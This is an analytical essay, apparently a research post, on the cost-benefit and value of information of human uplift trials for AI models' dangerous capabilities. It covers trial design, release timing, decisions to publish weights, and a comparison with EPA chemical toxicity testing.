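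The control group can also hide an effect by using AI. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, that group's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured effect falls from threefold to twofold. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network. Only four of the 76 people in its internet group reported using AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. The problem could be much worse in a trial where participants work at home.

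AI models can change during a study, sometimes without notice. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity experiment saw a model refuse more requests after an update, and could no longer get the earlier version. More often, the model becomes outdated. The Active Site trial's result may not carry over to current models for this reason. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found from the trial's transcripts that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

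Studies also cover only some of the ways to cause harm. Researchers choose one route and a limited set of tools to keep the experiment manageable, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

False alarms have other causes. Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they work or how soon they give up. Blinding the assessors, as Active Site did, doesn't prevent this. Some of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience in evaluating AI models or writing prompts, so they may have gained more from AI than ordinary beginners would. Researchers also usually simplify the task. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and tested the skills separately, so even a large effect would not have shown that novices could complete a real project.

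Testing many outcomes also produces false positives. Among participants who attended nearly every session of the Active Site trial, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested the main outcome and four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. The difference may well be real, because the AI group also did better on many other steps, but it is weaker evidence than a P value of 0.025 from a single planned test would be.

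Comparing people who have AI with people who have very old tools can exaggerate what one release adds. Anthropic measures uplift against tools available in 2023. This prevents a series of small improvements from passing unnoticed, but some of the uplift would exist even if the company never released its new model. The developer needs a comparison with old tools to judge whether the model is dangerous, and a comparison with the tools people already have to estimate how much harm its release would add.

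### When people refuse to work without AI

Software development shows how quickly a result can become outdated. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and others without it. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On the same log-normal approximation, this result favours no effect over a 20% saving in time by more than 10,000 to 1. METR (2025) was still concerned that people would overgeneralise and conclude that AI tools were not capable or useful.

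METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less. The earlier result may have been accurate for AI tools in early 2025, but within a year it was a poor predictor of how the same developers would perform with AI.

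METR considers the second trial unreliable too. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, so it probably underestimated the effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

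Similar problems could affect trials on dangerous capabilities as AI becomes a normal part of scientific work. METR considered several remedies, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with AI on every task or without it on every task. It warned that the last option could make people even less willing to join.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) gave every participant AI, randomly assigning them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

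This design suits a developer that has already judged an older model and wants to know how much a new one adds. But it doesn't measure either model's effect compared with no AI. The developer would have to estimate that by multiplying the results of several studies, and the errors would accumulate. The Active Site pooled estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, and a chain of three independent comparisons of that quality would be uncertain by a factor of 3.

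### Novices or experts

Novice trials arguably study the wrong people. Someone who already has most of the skills needed for a biological weapon may need help with only one or two steps, while a novice needs help with nearly all of them. Experts can also recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI has helped trained researchers more than it helped their participants. If experts gain dangerous abilities first, a novice trial could give a reassuring result after the danger has begun.

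The same relative uplift can also matter more for experts. Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles the chance of success for a million novices, from 0.01% to 0.02%, and for 10,000 specialists, from 5% to 10%. Another 100 novices and 500 specialists would then be capable of an attack. The added novices would create more risk than the added specialists only if a capable novice were more than five times as likely as a capable specialist to attempt one.

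Trials with experts could also need fewer people. At the error rates Active Site used, a trial needs about 470 participants per group to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%, but only about 43 to detect a rise from 30% to 60%. This advantage comes from the higher success rate, so researchers can get some of it by giving novices an easier task, though that task would be less like the real threat.

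The evidence on who gains most from AI is mixed. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that in chemistry the model helped users with more expertise more, but still gave non-experts significant uplift over a group that had only the internet. In biology, six two-person teams with access to AI designed a defence against a hypothetical plant disease. Each team paired a specialist in using AI with a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist in three teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

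Six teams are too few to establish that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. If specialist teams still beat generalist ones two times in three, generalists would take both places about 8% of the time under a standard model of rankings. The likelihood ratio is only 2.4, although Anthropic called this result its strongest single sign that the model might be near the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The study also had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much time AI saved. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without it.

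The generalists had PhDs, so none of this evidence comes from true novices. It still weakens the assumption that the most specialised people always gain first. Experts who tested Mythos Preview had also found that it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may simply miss its errors outside their own field.

The choice of participants should depend on which decision is still open. Anthropic and OpenAI already apply strong safeguards against novices getting help with known biological weapons, so their open decision is usually about the next threshold, and a study with trained scientists is a better use of their money. A developer that has a weaker model without such safeguards, or that plans to publish its weights, has more reason to pay for a novice trial.

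A reassuring result from specialists should not be treated as clearing the AI for everyone else. If AI can replace specialist knowledge, it may help a leading virologist only a little but a competent microbiologist a great deal. A developer that can afford only one study for the higher threshold should probably recruit scientists with general training, who are far more numerous than leading specialists and easier to find.

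## The cost of delay

So far, the running example has assumed that the study's result arrives before the developer decides, and that waiting for it costs nothing. A developer with a finished model can rarely count on either. Suppose the study takes 12 weeks and the model has 26 weeks at the frontier, after which newer models displace it and equally capable ones are easy to get. While the study runs, the developer can do one of three things:

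- hold the release until the result arrives
- release first with ordinary safeguards, and tighten them if the study reports danger
- start strict, with strong safeguards, and relax them if the study clears the model

### Three ways to wait

Holding keeps the study's full value. At a 10% prior probability of danger, the study is worth $10.9 million, or $8.9 million after subtracting its price. Holding therefore beats having no study only if each of the 12 weeks of delay costs less than about $0.74 million. This limit is generous because it assumes the model still gets its full 26 weeks after a late start.

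Releasing the model first avoids the delay, but the study's result can then be used for only part of the model's life. If harm and safeguard costs are spread evenly over the 26 weeks, the result can affect only the last 14. The study's value therefore falls to 14/26 of $10.9 million, which is $5.9 million, or $3.9 million after subtracting the study's price. Releasing first is better than holding if a week of delay costs more than about $0.42 million.

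A developer whose prior probability is above the 15% boundary does better to start strict. At 30%, an immediate result would be worth $8.7 million. A result after 12 weeks is worth $4.7 million, or about $2.7 million after subtracting the study's price.

The table compares each choice with taking the best action and running no study.

| During the study, the developer | Net benefit at p = 0.10 ($ million) | Net benefit at p = 0.30 ($ million) |
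|---|---|---|
| holds the release | 8.9 minus the cost of delay | 6.7 minus the cost of delay |
| releases first | 3.9 | −11.2 |
| starts strict | −0.7 | 2.7 |

A developer that doesn't wait for the study's results should begin with the action its current evidence favours, because starting with the wrong action can cause greater losses than the study prevents.

The study's value if the model is released first also depends on when the harm happens. If three quarters of the harm came in the first 12 weeks, because attackers rushed to use the model before anyone tightened the safeguards, the study would be worth about $1.3 million, less than its price.

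The safeguards must also be ready. If the developer needs another eight weeks to build them after a report of danger, only six weeks of the model's life remain and the net benefit falls to about $0.5 million. Righetti argues in his essay for METR that developers should have tested safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them. But if building them accounts for $12 million of the $30 million, a developer that builds early spends $12 million to protect a benefit of about $7 million. That is a bad bargain for a single model, but it makes sense if later models can use the same filters.

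At a 10% prior probability, releasing first covers the study's price only if the result arrives within about 21 weeks. The Active Site paper appeared more than 21 weeks after the last session. A developer with early access to the data could have acted sooner, but not if it had started designing the trial the day it finished its model.

### Release schedules

Developers usually release a model within weeks of finishing it, and Righetti calls this a fundamental mismatch with the time a rigorous trial takes.

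The mismatch has since grown. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) measured the average number of days between flagship models, using 67 releases from seven developers.

| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | – | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | – | 103 | 52 | 35 |

At the 2025 average rate, there would be four releases during an eight-week trial, the same number Righetti counted during the Active Site trial. At the 2026 average, there would be seven. Segreto warns that much of the acceleration across the industry comes from more companies releasing models, and that part of each company's own acceleration came from switching to smaller, more frequent updates. Still, a 12-week study now spans two or three releases by the developer that commissioned it.

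Twenty-six weeks is a generous estimate of a model's commercial life. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks models by a combined score on more than 50 benchmarks. The 17 models that topped its ranking between February 2024 and June 2026 led for a median of about seven weeks. Only two of them led for more than 12 weeks, as GPT-4 had before them. However, customers don't abandon a model on the day another overtakes it, and the new leader may come from the same company.

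Harm depends more on how soon an attacker could get an equally capable model without safeguards. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or six months by a stricter test. Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The example assumes a gap of six months, or 26 weeks. If the gap were four months, or about 17 weeks, and the totals for harm and safeguards stayed the same, releasing first would have a net benefit of only $1.2 million.

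Testing has also become faster, but mostly where it is automated. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company built its automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. After announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, OpenAI took 25 days to settle the question. That is quick for an investigation with outside experts, but a laboratory trial with beginners would take far longer.

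Starting the study before the model is finished would reduce the delay. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it would let outside groups test models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). If the 12-week study began six weeks before release, the result would arrive with 20 weeks left, and the net benefit of releasing first would rise from $3.9 million to $6.4 million. However, participants would be using an unfinished model, so a clearance might not apply to the finished one, though a report of danger probably would.

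Another approach is to require a minimum wait. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a law barring developers from using a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after they register it with an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A 12-week study takes 84 days, so it would fit only near the top of that range.

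### What a week of delay costs

For a large developer, $0.74 million a week is very little. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If holding back a new model reduced the sales of a company that size by 4%, the company would lose about $50 million a week.

At $50 million a week, a 12-week hold costs $600 million, while the study is worth $10.9 million. Holding would be better than having no study only if the cost of safeguards (C) and the expected harm (H) were both about 55 times larger, at $1.7 billion and about $11 billion. For holding to be better than releasing first, both would have to be about 120 times larger. Raising H alone would not justify holding, because a developer that can prevent enormous harm for $30 million should do so without waiting for a study.

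An expected harm of $11 billion from one release is high but not absurd. Forecasts in the 2025 and 2026 surveys imply a worldwide expected harm of $3.5 billion to $8.3 billion a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people. Righetti's estimate of $100 billion a year would be enough to reach $11 billion if a single release accounted for about a fifth of the risk over six months.

However, revenue is the wrong measure of what society loses. When a developer holds a model back, most of its customers keep using an older model or go to a rival. These customers lose only the difference in value between the new model and the next best one, and the rival gains sales. Suppose customers would get $70 million of value a week from the new model and can get $60 million from the alternatives. If the alternatives cost about as much to run, society loses $10 million a week, even if the developer loses $50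 million in sales. The hold is then better than having no study if H is above about $2.2 billion, with C scaled up to match.

This reasoning applies when one developer waits alone. If every developer waited, perhaps by agreement, customers could not switch to a rival's new model, and the loss to society would be much closer to the full value of the improvement.

Revenue also omits some benefits, because people who benefit from a medical discovery or a repaired security flaw usually pay the AI company nothing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given that model to selected partners so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The timing doesn't prove that the model caused the whole increase,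 but it suggests that delaying defenders' access by a few months could cause substantial harm that no company's accounts would show. Developers might reduce that harm by giving defenders access before the public, as Anthropic did.

Lost competitive position is harder to count. A company that falls behind may lose customers for good, which matters a lot to the company and much less to everyone else. It becomes a harm to society if those customers move to a developer with weaker safeguards. Karnofsky sets what he calls a high bar for safeguards, which is that the reduction in expected damage should outweigh their downsides for society, including delays to beneficial uses and restrictions on them.

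A developer's private interest can also favour delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that keeping a model behind a company's own service protects subscription income and usage data, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company that earns this income and ignores what outside defenders lose may restrict a model too much. One that wants its model to become an industry standard, and won't bear the losses from misuse, may release it too freely. A developer's own estimate of the cost of delay can therefore be too high or too low, so a regulator or outside funder needs a separate estimate.

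### Releases that nobody can undo

Releasing a model before the study finishes works only if the developer can still act on the result. Righetti accepts a few months of higher risk for a model on the company's own servers if misuse is unlikely, because the company can tighten its safeguards later. He makes exceptions for releases that nobody can roll back, for cases where the stakes in the meantime are intolerable, and for long gaps between trials. Published weights are the clearest example of a release that can't be rolled back, because once people have copies, the developer can't recall them or stop a skilled user from removing the safeguards.

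Economists developed the theory of such choices for dams and forests. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Claude Henry showed that an irreversible choice has an extra cost when better information is on its way. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that someone could turn into farmland. Clearing it today rules out preserving it next year, while leaving it alone keeps both choices open, and biologists may find out what it contains in the meantime.

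*Quasi-option value* is the gain from being able to use information that arrives while a decision is delayed. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) define it as the value of waiting when the information will arrive before the next decision, minus the value of waiting when it won't.

Suppose the developer in the running example is deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If the model is dangerous, publishing causes $200 million of harm. Not publishing gives up benefits worth $30 million. A developer that ignores the study publishes today, because the expected loss from publishing is $20 million, less than the $30 million lost by not publishing. If the developer waits 12 weeks for the study's results, its expected loss is $9.1 million. Without a study, waiting would only postpone the same choice, and the expected loss would still be $20 million. The quasi-option value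 is the difference, $10.9 million.

This is the same as the value of sample information, because the study is the only thing the developer expects to learn from. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that when the choice is all or nothing, quasi-option value can't exceed the total value of information in the decision. The ceiling is therefore still $17 million. Irreversibility doesn't make the study more informative, but it does mean that a study that reports after publication is worth nothing to this decision. The developer therefore has to either hold publication until the study reports or publish without it.

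Publishing at once can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann reject the reading of Arrow and Fisher that irreversible actions are always wrong. Irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting now, but the decision maker still weighs benefits against costs as usual. If each week without the weights cost $1 million, a 12-week delay would cost $12 million, more than the study's value of $8.9 million after its price, and the developer should publish without it. The OECD adds that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. A hold has no quasi-option value if no study is under way or if the study could not change the decision.

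OpenAI faced this choice in July 2025, shortly before it planned to publish a model's weights for the first time in years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. The model came out on August 5, about three weeks late. Before publishing it, OpenAI tested what a malicious user could do by training the model further, which was the right question because nobody can recall published weights. Three weeks was long enough for tests of that sort but would have been too short for a trial with people.

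A developer can greatly reduce the harm from delaying the release of a model's weights by first offering the model on its own servers. Most users then get most of the benefit, and what remains is the loss from not having their own copy. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026, but published the weights only 11 days later. OpenAI waited 264 days between announcing GPT-2 in 2019 and publishing its largest version, long enough for three consecutive 12-week studies. The weights for Commey's other three examples, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's 2025 model, were published the day the models were announced.

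Some information comes only from use. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill to find out whether there is any. If only an irreversible act can produce the information, the case for taking some of that action early is stronger. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both learning by doing, which risks scaling up a dangerous technology irreversibly, and learning by waiting, which delays the technology's benefits.

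A small, reversible trial can avoid much of this conflict. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies companies deciding whether to adopt AI, proves that greater uncertainty never lowers the value of postponing an irreversible commitment or of running a limited pilot. In both cases the company can decline to go further if the result is bad and keep the gains if it is good. A developer that offers its model to selected users on its own servers has a similar option, and can watch how people use it while the human study runs. This won't answer every question, because the selected users will include few terrorists and chat logs don't show whether a beginner succeeds in a laboratory.

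### Who a hold keeps waiting

Holding back weights helps only if it delays the people who would misuse them. Commey's model divides those waiting for the weights into sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. Sophisticated attackers may steal the weights, copy the AI system's behaviour or use a foreign equivalent. If they find a substitute faster than defenders do, withholding the weights gives these attackers an advantage.

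Over 12 weeks the effect is small. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of about 1.05 years to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. At those rates, 20% of the attackers and 15% of the defenders would have found one by the end of the study. The hold would delay both groups almost equally and would also delay the opportunists, who have few other sources.

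The developer can use the time to give defenders a head start. With the same baseline, there is about a 40% chance that a selected defender puts protection in place within 12 weeks and before a sophisticated attacker finds a substitute. This benefit offsets some of the loss from waiting for the study, whatever the result. In biology the head start may help less, since a vaccine or a stockpile of masks takes far longer to prepare than a software patch.

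Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and permanent control's share rose to 32% when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions. The results still show that neither openness nor caution is best by default, and that the best policy depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how long attackers take to find a substitute.

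### Is a slower release a cost at all?

The calculations above treat every week of delay as a loss, but many people who worry about advanced AI would count it as a gain. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that slowing the growth of capabilities could give safety research and testing an extra year or two. Gan also discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit the existential risk that each leading company may create to, for example, 1% a month.

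In one scenario from Gan's own model of such a slowdown, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research. It later repeats its original path of development, using whatever computing power that path needs and keeping the rest on safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and get no services for the first two years. If safety research proves more productive, 7.5 months of research is enough to meet the same limits on risk and delay, and customers lose 4.1%. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But for anyone who accepts figures even roughly like these, the lost services matter much less than the reduction in risk.

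The case against slow releases rests partly on the same fears. Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that when companies use stronger models internally than they release, the public can't see how far AI has advanced and the race between developers intensifies. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Delay could also let a less careful rival take the lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading one stopped advancing. A 12-week stop would use up nearly a quarter of that margin, and the margin between companies is much smaller.

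The two sides are partly talking about different delays. Amodei and the AI Futures Project want to slow the development of stronger models. Delaying a finished model's public release doesn't do this if its developer keeps using it to build the next one. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how much capabilities increase. Delaying release reduces some of the danger from use, because outsiders can't misuse the model yet, but it doesn't reduce the danger from moving to a stronger model unless training also stops. Brinton's objection therefore applies to a 12-week wait for an uplift study, but the benefits Gan calculates don't.

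Someone who still thinks a later release is better in itself can enter a negative cost of delay. This makes holding the release look better, but that benefit should not count towards the study's value, because the developer could delay the release just as long without paying $2 million for a trial. The study should be judged on what its result adds to a hold that would happen anyway. In the running example, that is $8.9 million at a 10% prior probability and nothing at 1%.

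## A regulator's comparison of a fast test and a slow one

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published a value-of-information analysis that compares a fast test with a slow one for untested industrial chemicals and estimates the cost of waiting. About 42,000 chemicals are in commercial use in the United States. According to the draft of the analysis, EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), only 15% have results from standard repeated-dose animal tests, and 1.8% have a federal assessment of how much a person can safely take in.

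The slow route is a two-year rodent study followed by a traditional assessment. Researchers test at least three doses, each on at least 100 animals, and pathologists examine the organs. EPA staff then weigh all the evidence, and outside experts review their conclusions. The EPA assumes the whole process takes eight years and costs about $4 million.

In the fast test, researchers give rats the chemical for five days, measure gene activity in 12 tissues and look for the dose below which the chemical causes no coordinated changes. They divide that dose by a safety factor to get a safe daily dose for people. The test takes less than a year and costs about $200,000, but it doesn't show which disease the chemical might cause.

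### How the calculation works

*A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) compares toxicity tests by the cost of each year in which a regulator can make the correct decision. This measure accounts for the time that testing takes, which earlier analyses, such as one by Yokota and colleagues (2004), did not explicitly count. In the paper's worked example, a $5 million test takes ten years and leads to the correct decision 90% of the time. Over a 20-year period, each correct year costs $0.85 million. By the same formula, making the test always correct would lower this to $0.76 million, while shortening it to two years would lower it to $0.42 million. However, the method gives every correct decision the same weight, whether it saves thousands of lives or none.

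Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, developed the fuller method that the EPA used. It starts with the prior uncertainty about the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic. In their main hypothetical example, this dose could lie within a range of seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. A fast test, which takes one year and costs $5,000, reduces this to a posterior uncertainty of four orders of magnitude. A slow test, which takes five years and costs $5 million, reduces it to two.

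For each possible result, the regulator estimates how many people the chemical would harm and chooses how far to reduce exposure. The total cost over 20 years is the cost of illness or death plus the cost of the controls. The table shows how much each test is expected to reduce this total for a chemical that can kill.

| $ million | Fast test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the result came at once | 9,817 | 11,272 |
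| Cost of delay | 2,859 | 13,536 |
| Value of the delayed result | 6,958 | −2,263 |
| Price of the test | 0.005 | 5 |
| Net benefit | 6,958 | −2,268 |

The third row shows what Hagiwara and colleagues call the expected value of delayed sample information. The slow test gives the better answer, but people stay exposed for four more years while the regulator waits. Even perfect information about toxicity would be worth minus $2.0 billion if it took five years, compared with $11.6 billion if it came at once.

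Perfect information can have a negative value here because Hagiwara and colleagues assume that a regulator that orders a test puts off all controls until the result arrives. On the evidence it already has, the regulator would do best to cut exposure by 73%. It could make that cut now and adjust it later, like the developer that starts with strong safeguards and relaxes them if the study clears the model. Apart from the price of the test, it could then expect to do at least as well as without testing. This approach may be impractical if the controls require an expensive treatment plant, but where it is practical, Hagiwara and colleagues overstate the case against slow tests.

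### Two kinds of regulator

The table describes a cost-benefit regulator, which imposes controls when their expected health benefits are worth more than their cost. Hagiwara and colleagues also model a fixed-limit regulator, which doesn't consider what controls cost. It cuts exposure by 90% if there is at least a 95% probability that the risk is above a set limit, and leaves the chemical alone if there is at least a 95% probability that the risk is below it. Otherwise it can't decide, and people stay exposed.

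A fixed-limit regulator that can't decide loses nothing by waiting for a test, compared with not testing, because it would have done nothing anyway. But it needs precise evidence to impose controls. When the prior range is five orders of magnitude instead of seven, the fast test provides enough evidence 0.1% of the time and the slow test 9.6% of the time. The slow test then has a net benefit of $1.4 billion, despite the longer wait, compared with $0.17 billion for the fast test.

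### What the EPA found

The EPA's *Value of Information Case Study* (Paoli, October 2023) replaced these hypothetical tests with the real ones. It used exposure estimates for 1,578 chemicals and toxicity data on about 600 to set up nine baseline scenarios, then varied the inputs to produce results from 153 scenarios for each regulator. The cost-benefit regulator preferred the fast test in all 153. The slow test had a negative net benefit in 73 of them (48%). The fast test also had a negative net benefit in 29 (19%), but its loss was smaller than the slow test's. The fixed-limit regulator preferred the fast test in 127 scenarios (83%).

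The final report, *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024), came out in mid-2024. *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product* (Harrill, 2024) gives the final report's results for 180 scenarios per regulator. For the cost-benefit regulator, the fast test was best in 82% of scenarios and no testing was best in 18%. The fast test's share is lower than the earlier 100% mainly because the final figures count no testing as an option.

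For the fixed-limit regulator, Harrill reports that the fast test was best in 89% of scenarios by net benefit and 99% by return on investment, which is net benefit divided by the price of the test. Not testing at all was best in 7.2%. The 99% and the 7.2% add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total. In the 2023 draft, the percentages for this regulator covered only scenarios in which some testing was needed. If the same is true of the final report, the fast test was best by net benefit in about 83% of all 180 scenarios, the same share as the year before.

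The baseline results show where each test does well. They are Harrill's figures for chemicals with medium variation in exposure between people.

| Net benefit ($ billion) | Cost-benefit regulator: fast test | Cost-benefit regulator: slow test | Fixed-limit regulator: fast test | Fixed-limit regulator: slow test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low average exposure | 12.9 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 100.9 | −25.9 | 217.1 | 134.7 |
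| High | −9.8 | −848.9 | 1,403.2 | 668.8 |

When exposure is high, the cost-benefit regulator already has enough reason to impose controls, so the harm from waiting, even for less than a year, outweighs the result's likely benefit. When exposure is low, waiting does little harm, and the fixed-limit regulator gets more from the slow test's precision.

At low exposure, the slow test's net benefit is four times as large as the fast test's, but it returns only about $800 for each dollar spent, compared with about $3,800 for the fast test. An agency with thousands of chemicals and a fixed budget has good reason to look at the return per dollar, but net benefit is the better guide for a decision about one chemical.

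The dollar amounts should not be taken literally, because a net benefit of $1.4 trillion from testing one chemical assumes that a very large number of Americans are exposed to it. According to EPA's *Board of Scientific Counselors Executive Committee Virtual Meeting Summary* (2024), Paoli told the board that the analysis was meant to cover a range of cases, not to give precise values for any one of them. He also said that discount rates of 3% and 7% led to the same conclusions as 5%.

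### What the reviewers objected to

An outside panel reviewed the draft in July 2023. The panel called the analysis "ambitious and appropriate" in the EPA Board of Scientific Counselors' *Responses to Charge Questions* and agreed that the fast test usually came out ahead, but warned against using the result to abolish the slow test in other contexts.

One objection was to the eight-year figure. The animal study takes only two of those years, and much of the rest is spent on assessment and review. The fast route saves time partly because its reports follow a fixed template and go through a shorter review. The panel suggested a fairer comparison in which the two-year study would use a similar template.

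The panel also doubted that regulators know nothing about an untested chemical, since they usually have at least a lethal dose from a simple experiment or a prediction from the chemical's structure. This is probably the most serious objection, because in Hagiwara and colleagues' own example, a narrower prior range can make the slow test better for a fixed-limit regulator.

The panel also criticized the inputs. The EPA had taken the cost of controls from rules on air pollution, although both tests are for chemicals that people swallow. It had estimated the fast test's uncertainty from 12 chemicals and the slow test's from 600. The panel also wanted the report to acknowledge that a test may be less valuable if it doesn't measure actual disease.

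In response, the EPA added scenarios in which the slow route took six or 14 years, the fast route took up to two, and the benefits accrued over 40 or 75 years. It also added one in which the slow test cost only $1 million. The fast test still came out ahead most of the time. But the final analysis continued to assume no specific knowledge of the chemical's toxicity, so it didn't fully address the panel's doubt about prior information.

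Simon, Ryman and Becker (2024), in *Value of information case study strongly supports use of the Threshold*, applied the EPA's method to an even faster option, the threshold of toxicological concern. This is a cautious safe dose that toxicologists derive from data on other chemicals, without a new animal test. The threshold had a lower cost of delay and a higher return on investment in all nine exposure scenarios. Simon is a consultant, and Ryman and Becker work for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, whose members would benefit from less testing. Becker had also sat on the panel that reviewed the EPA's draft. Their result is still what one would expect from the EPA's assumptions, because an analysis that assumes regulators leave people unprotected while they wait will tend to favour whichever option gives an answer soonest.

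### When an AI model is like an untested chemical

People are already exposed to these chemicals, so the harm from delay is mostly illness and death, and it is greatest when the chemical is most dangerous. An AI model that its developer hasn't released can't harm the public through misuse. Delaying its release deprives people of its benefits, and that loss is no larger if the model is dangerous.

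In the running example, suppose the developer can choose between the 12-week human study and a quick expert-graded study that takes two weeks, costs $100,000, detects 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. If both studies gave results immediately, the 12-week study would have the higher net benefit, $8.9 million against $6.4 million. If the model is already in use with ordinary safeguards and has 26 weeks left, the quick study is the better choice, much as in the EPA's analysis, with a net benefit of $5.9 million against $3.9 million.

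If the developer instead holds the model back until it has a result, the 12-week study is better as long as each week of delay costs less than $0.25 million. If the harm from a dangerous model and the cost of safeguards were both ten times as large, the quick study would still be better for the model in use, because the value lost by waiting would also grow tenfold. For the unreleased model, the 12-week study would be better unless a week of delay cost more than $4.2 million. Higher stakes are therefore a reason to choose the slower study only when the model has not been released.

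The closest AI counterpart to the EPA's problem is studying a model that is already available with only ordinary safeguards. A government deciding whether to restrict models already on the market faces this situation, as does a developer that releases first and plans to tighten its safeguards later. In the running example, releasing first at a 30% probability of danger lost money for the same reason that the slow chemical test had a negative value. The Active Site trial also studied models that the public could already use, so a faster answer could have been worth more than a somewhat more precise one.

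US law requires a full set of toxicity studies for pesticides used on food, but no particular studies for most industrial chemicals. The full set can cost $8 million to $16 million, according to Price and colleagues. An unreleased model is more like a new pesticide. While a company tests a new pesticide, farmers go without it and nobody eats it. So the EPA's results are a poor guide to how long a developer should hold back an unreleased model.

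Published weights look like the chemical case because exposure continues during the study, but the developer can no longer apply controls. The review panel made a similar point about chemicals, noting that a more precise test has limited value if the available technology can't reduce exposure further. A study of published weights could still help a government decide whether to stockpile vaccines or screen DNA orders.

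When the evidence is unclear, the fixed-limit regulator leaves people exposed until it is confident that the risk is too high, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have applied strong safeguards when they could not rule danger out. With safeguards in place, waiting for a study mostly means losing money and convenience, so a slow study is easier to justify than it was for the EPA.

The EPA also had much better evidence about its fast test. Harrill reports that researchers had compared gene activity with signs of toxicity for 140 chemicals, and that among those with long-term animal studies, the doses from the two methods correlated at 0.825. Very few AI models have had both automated tests and a large laboratory trial, so the error rates assumed above for the quick study are much less certain than the EPA's.

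For the model in use, a developer could combine both tests by running the quick study first and starting the 12-week study only if the quick one indicates danger, with strong safeguards in place while it waits. If the two studies' errors are unrelated, this sequence raises the expected net benefit from $5.9 million to about $6.5 million, and the developer has a 75% chance of not having to pay for the longer study.

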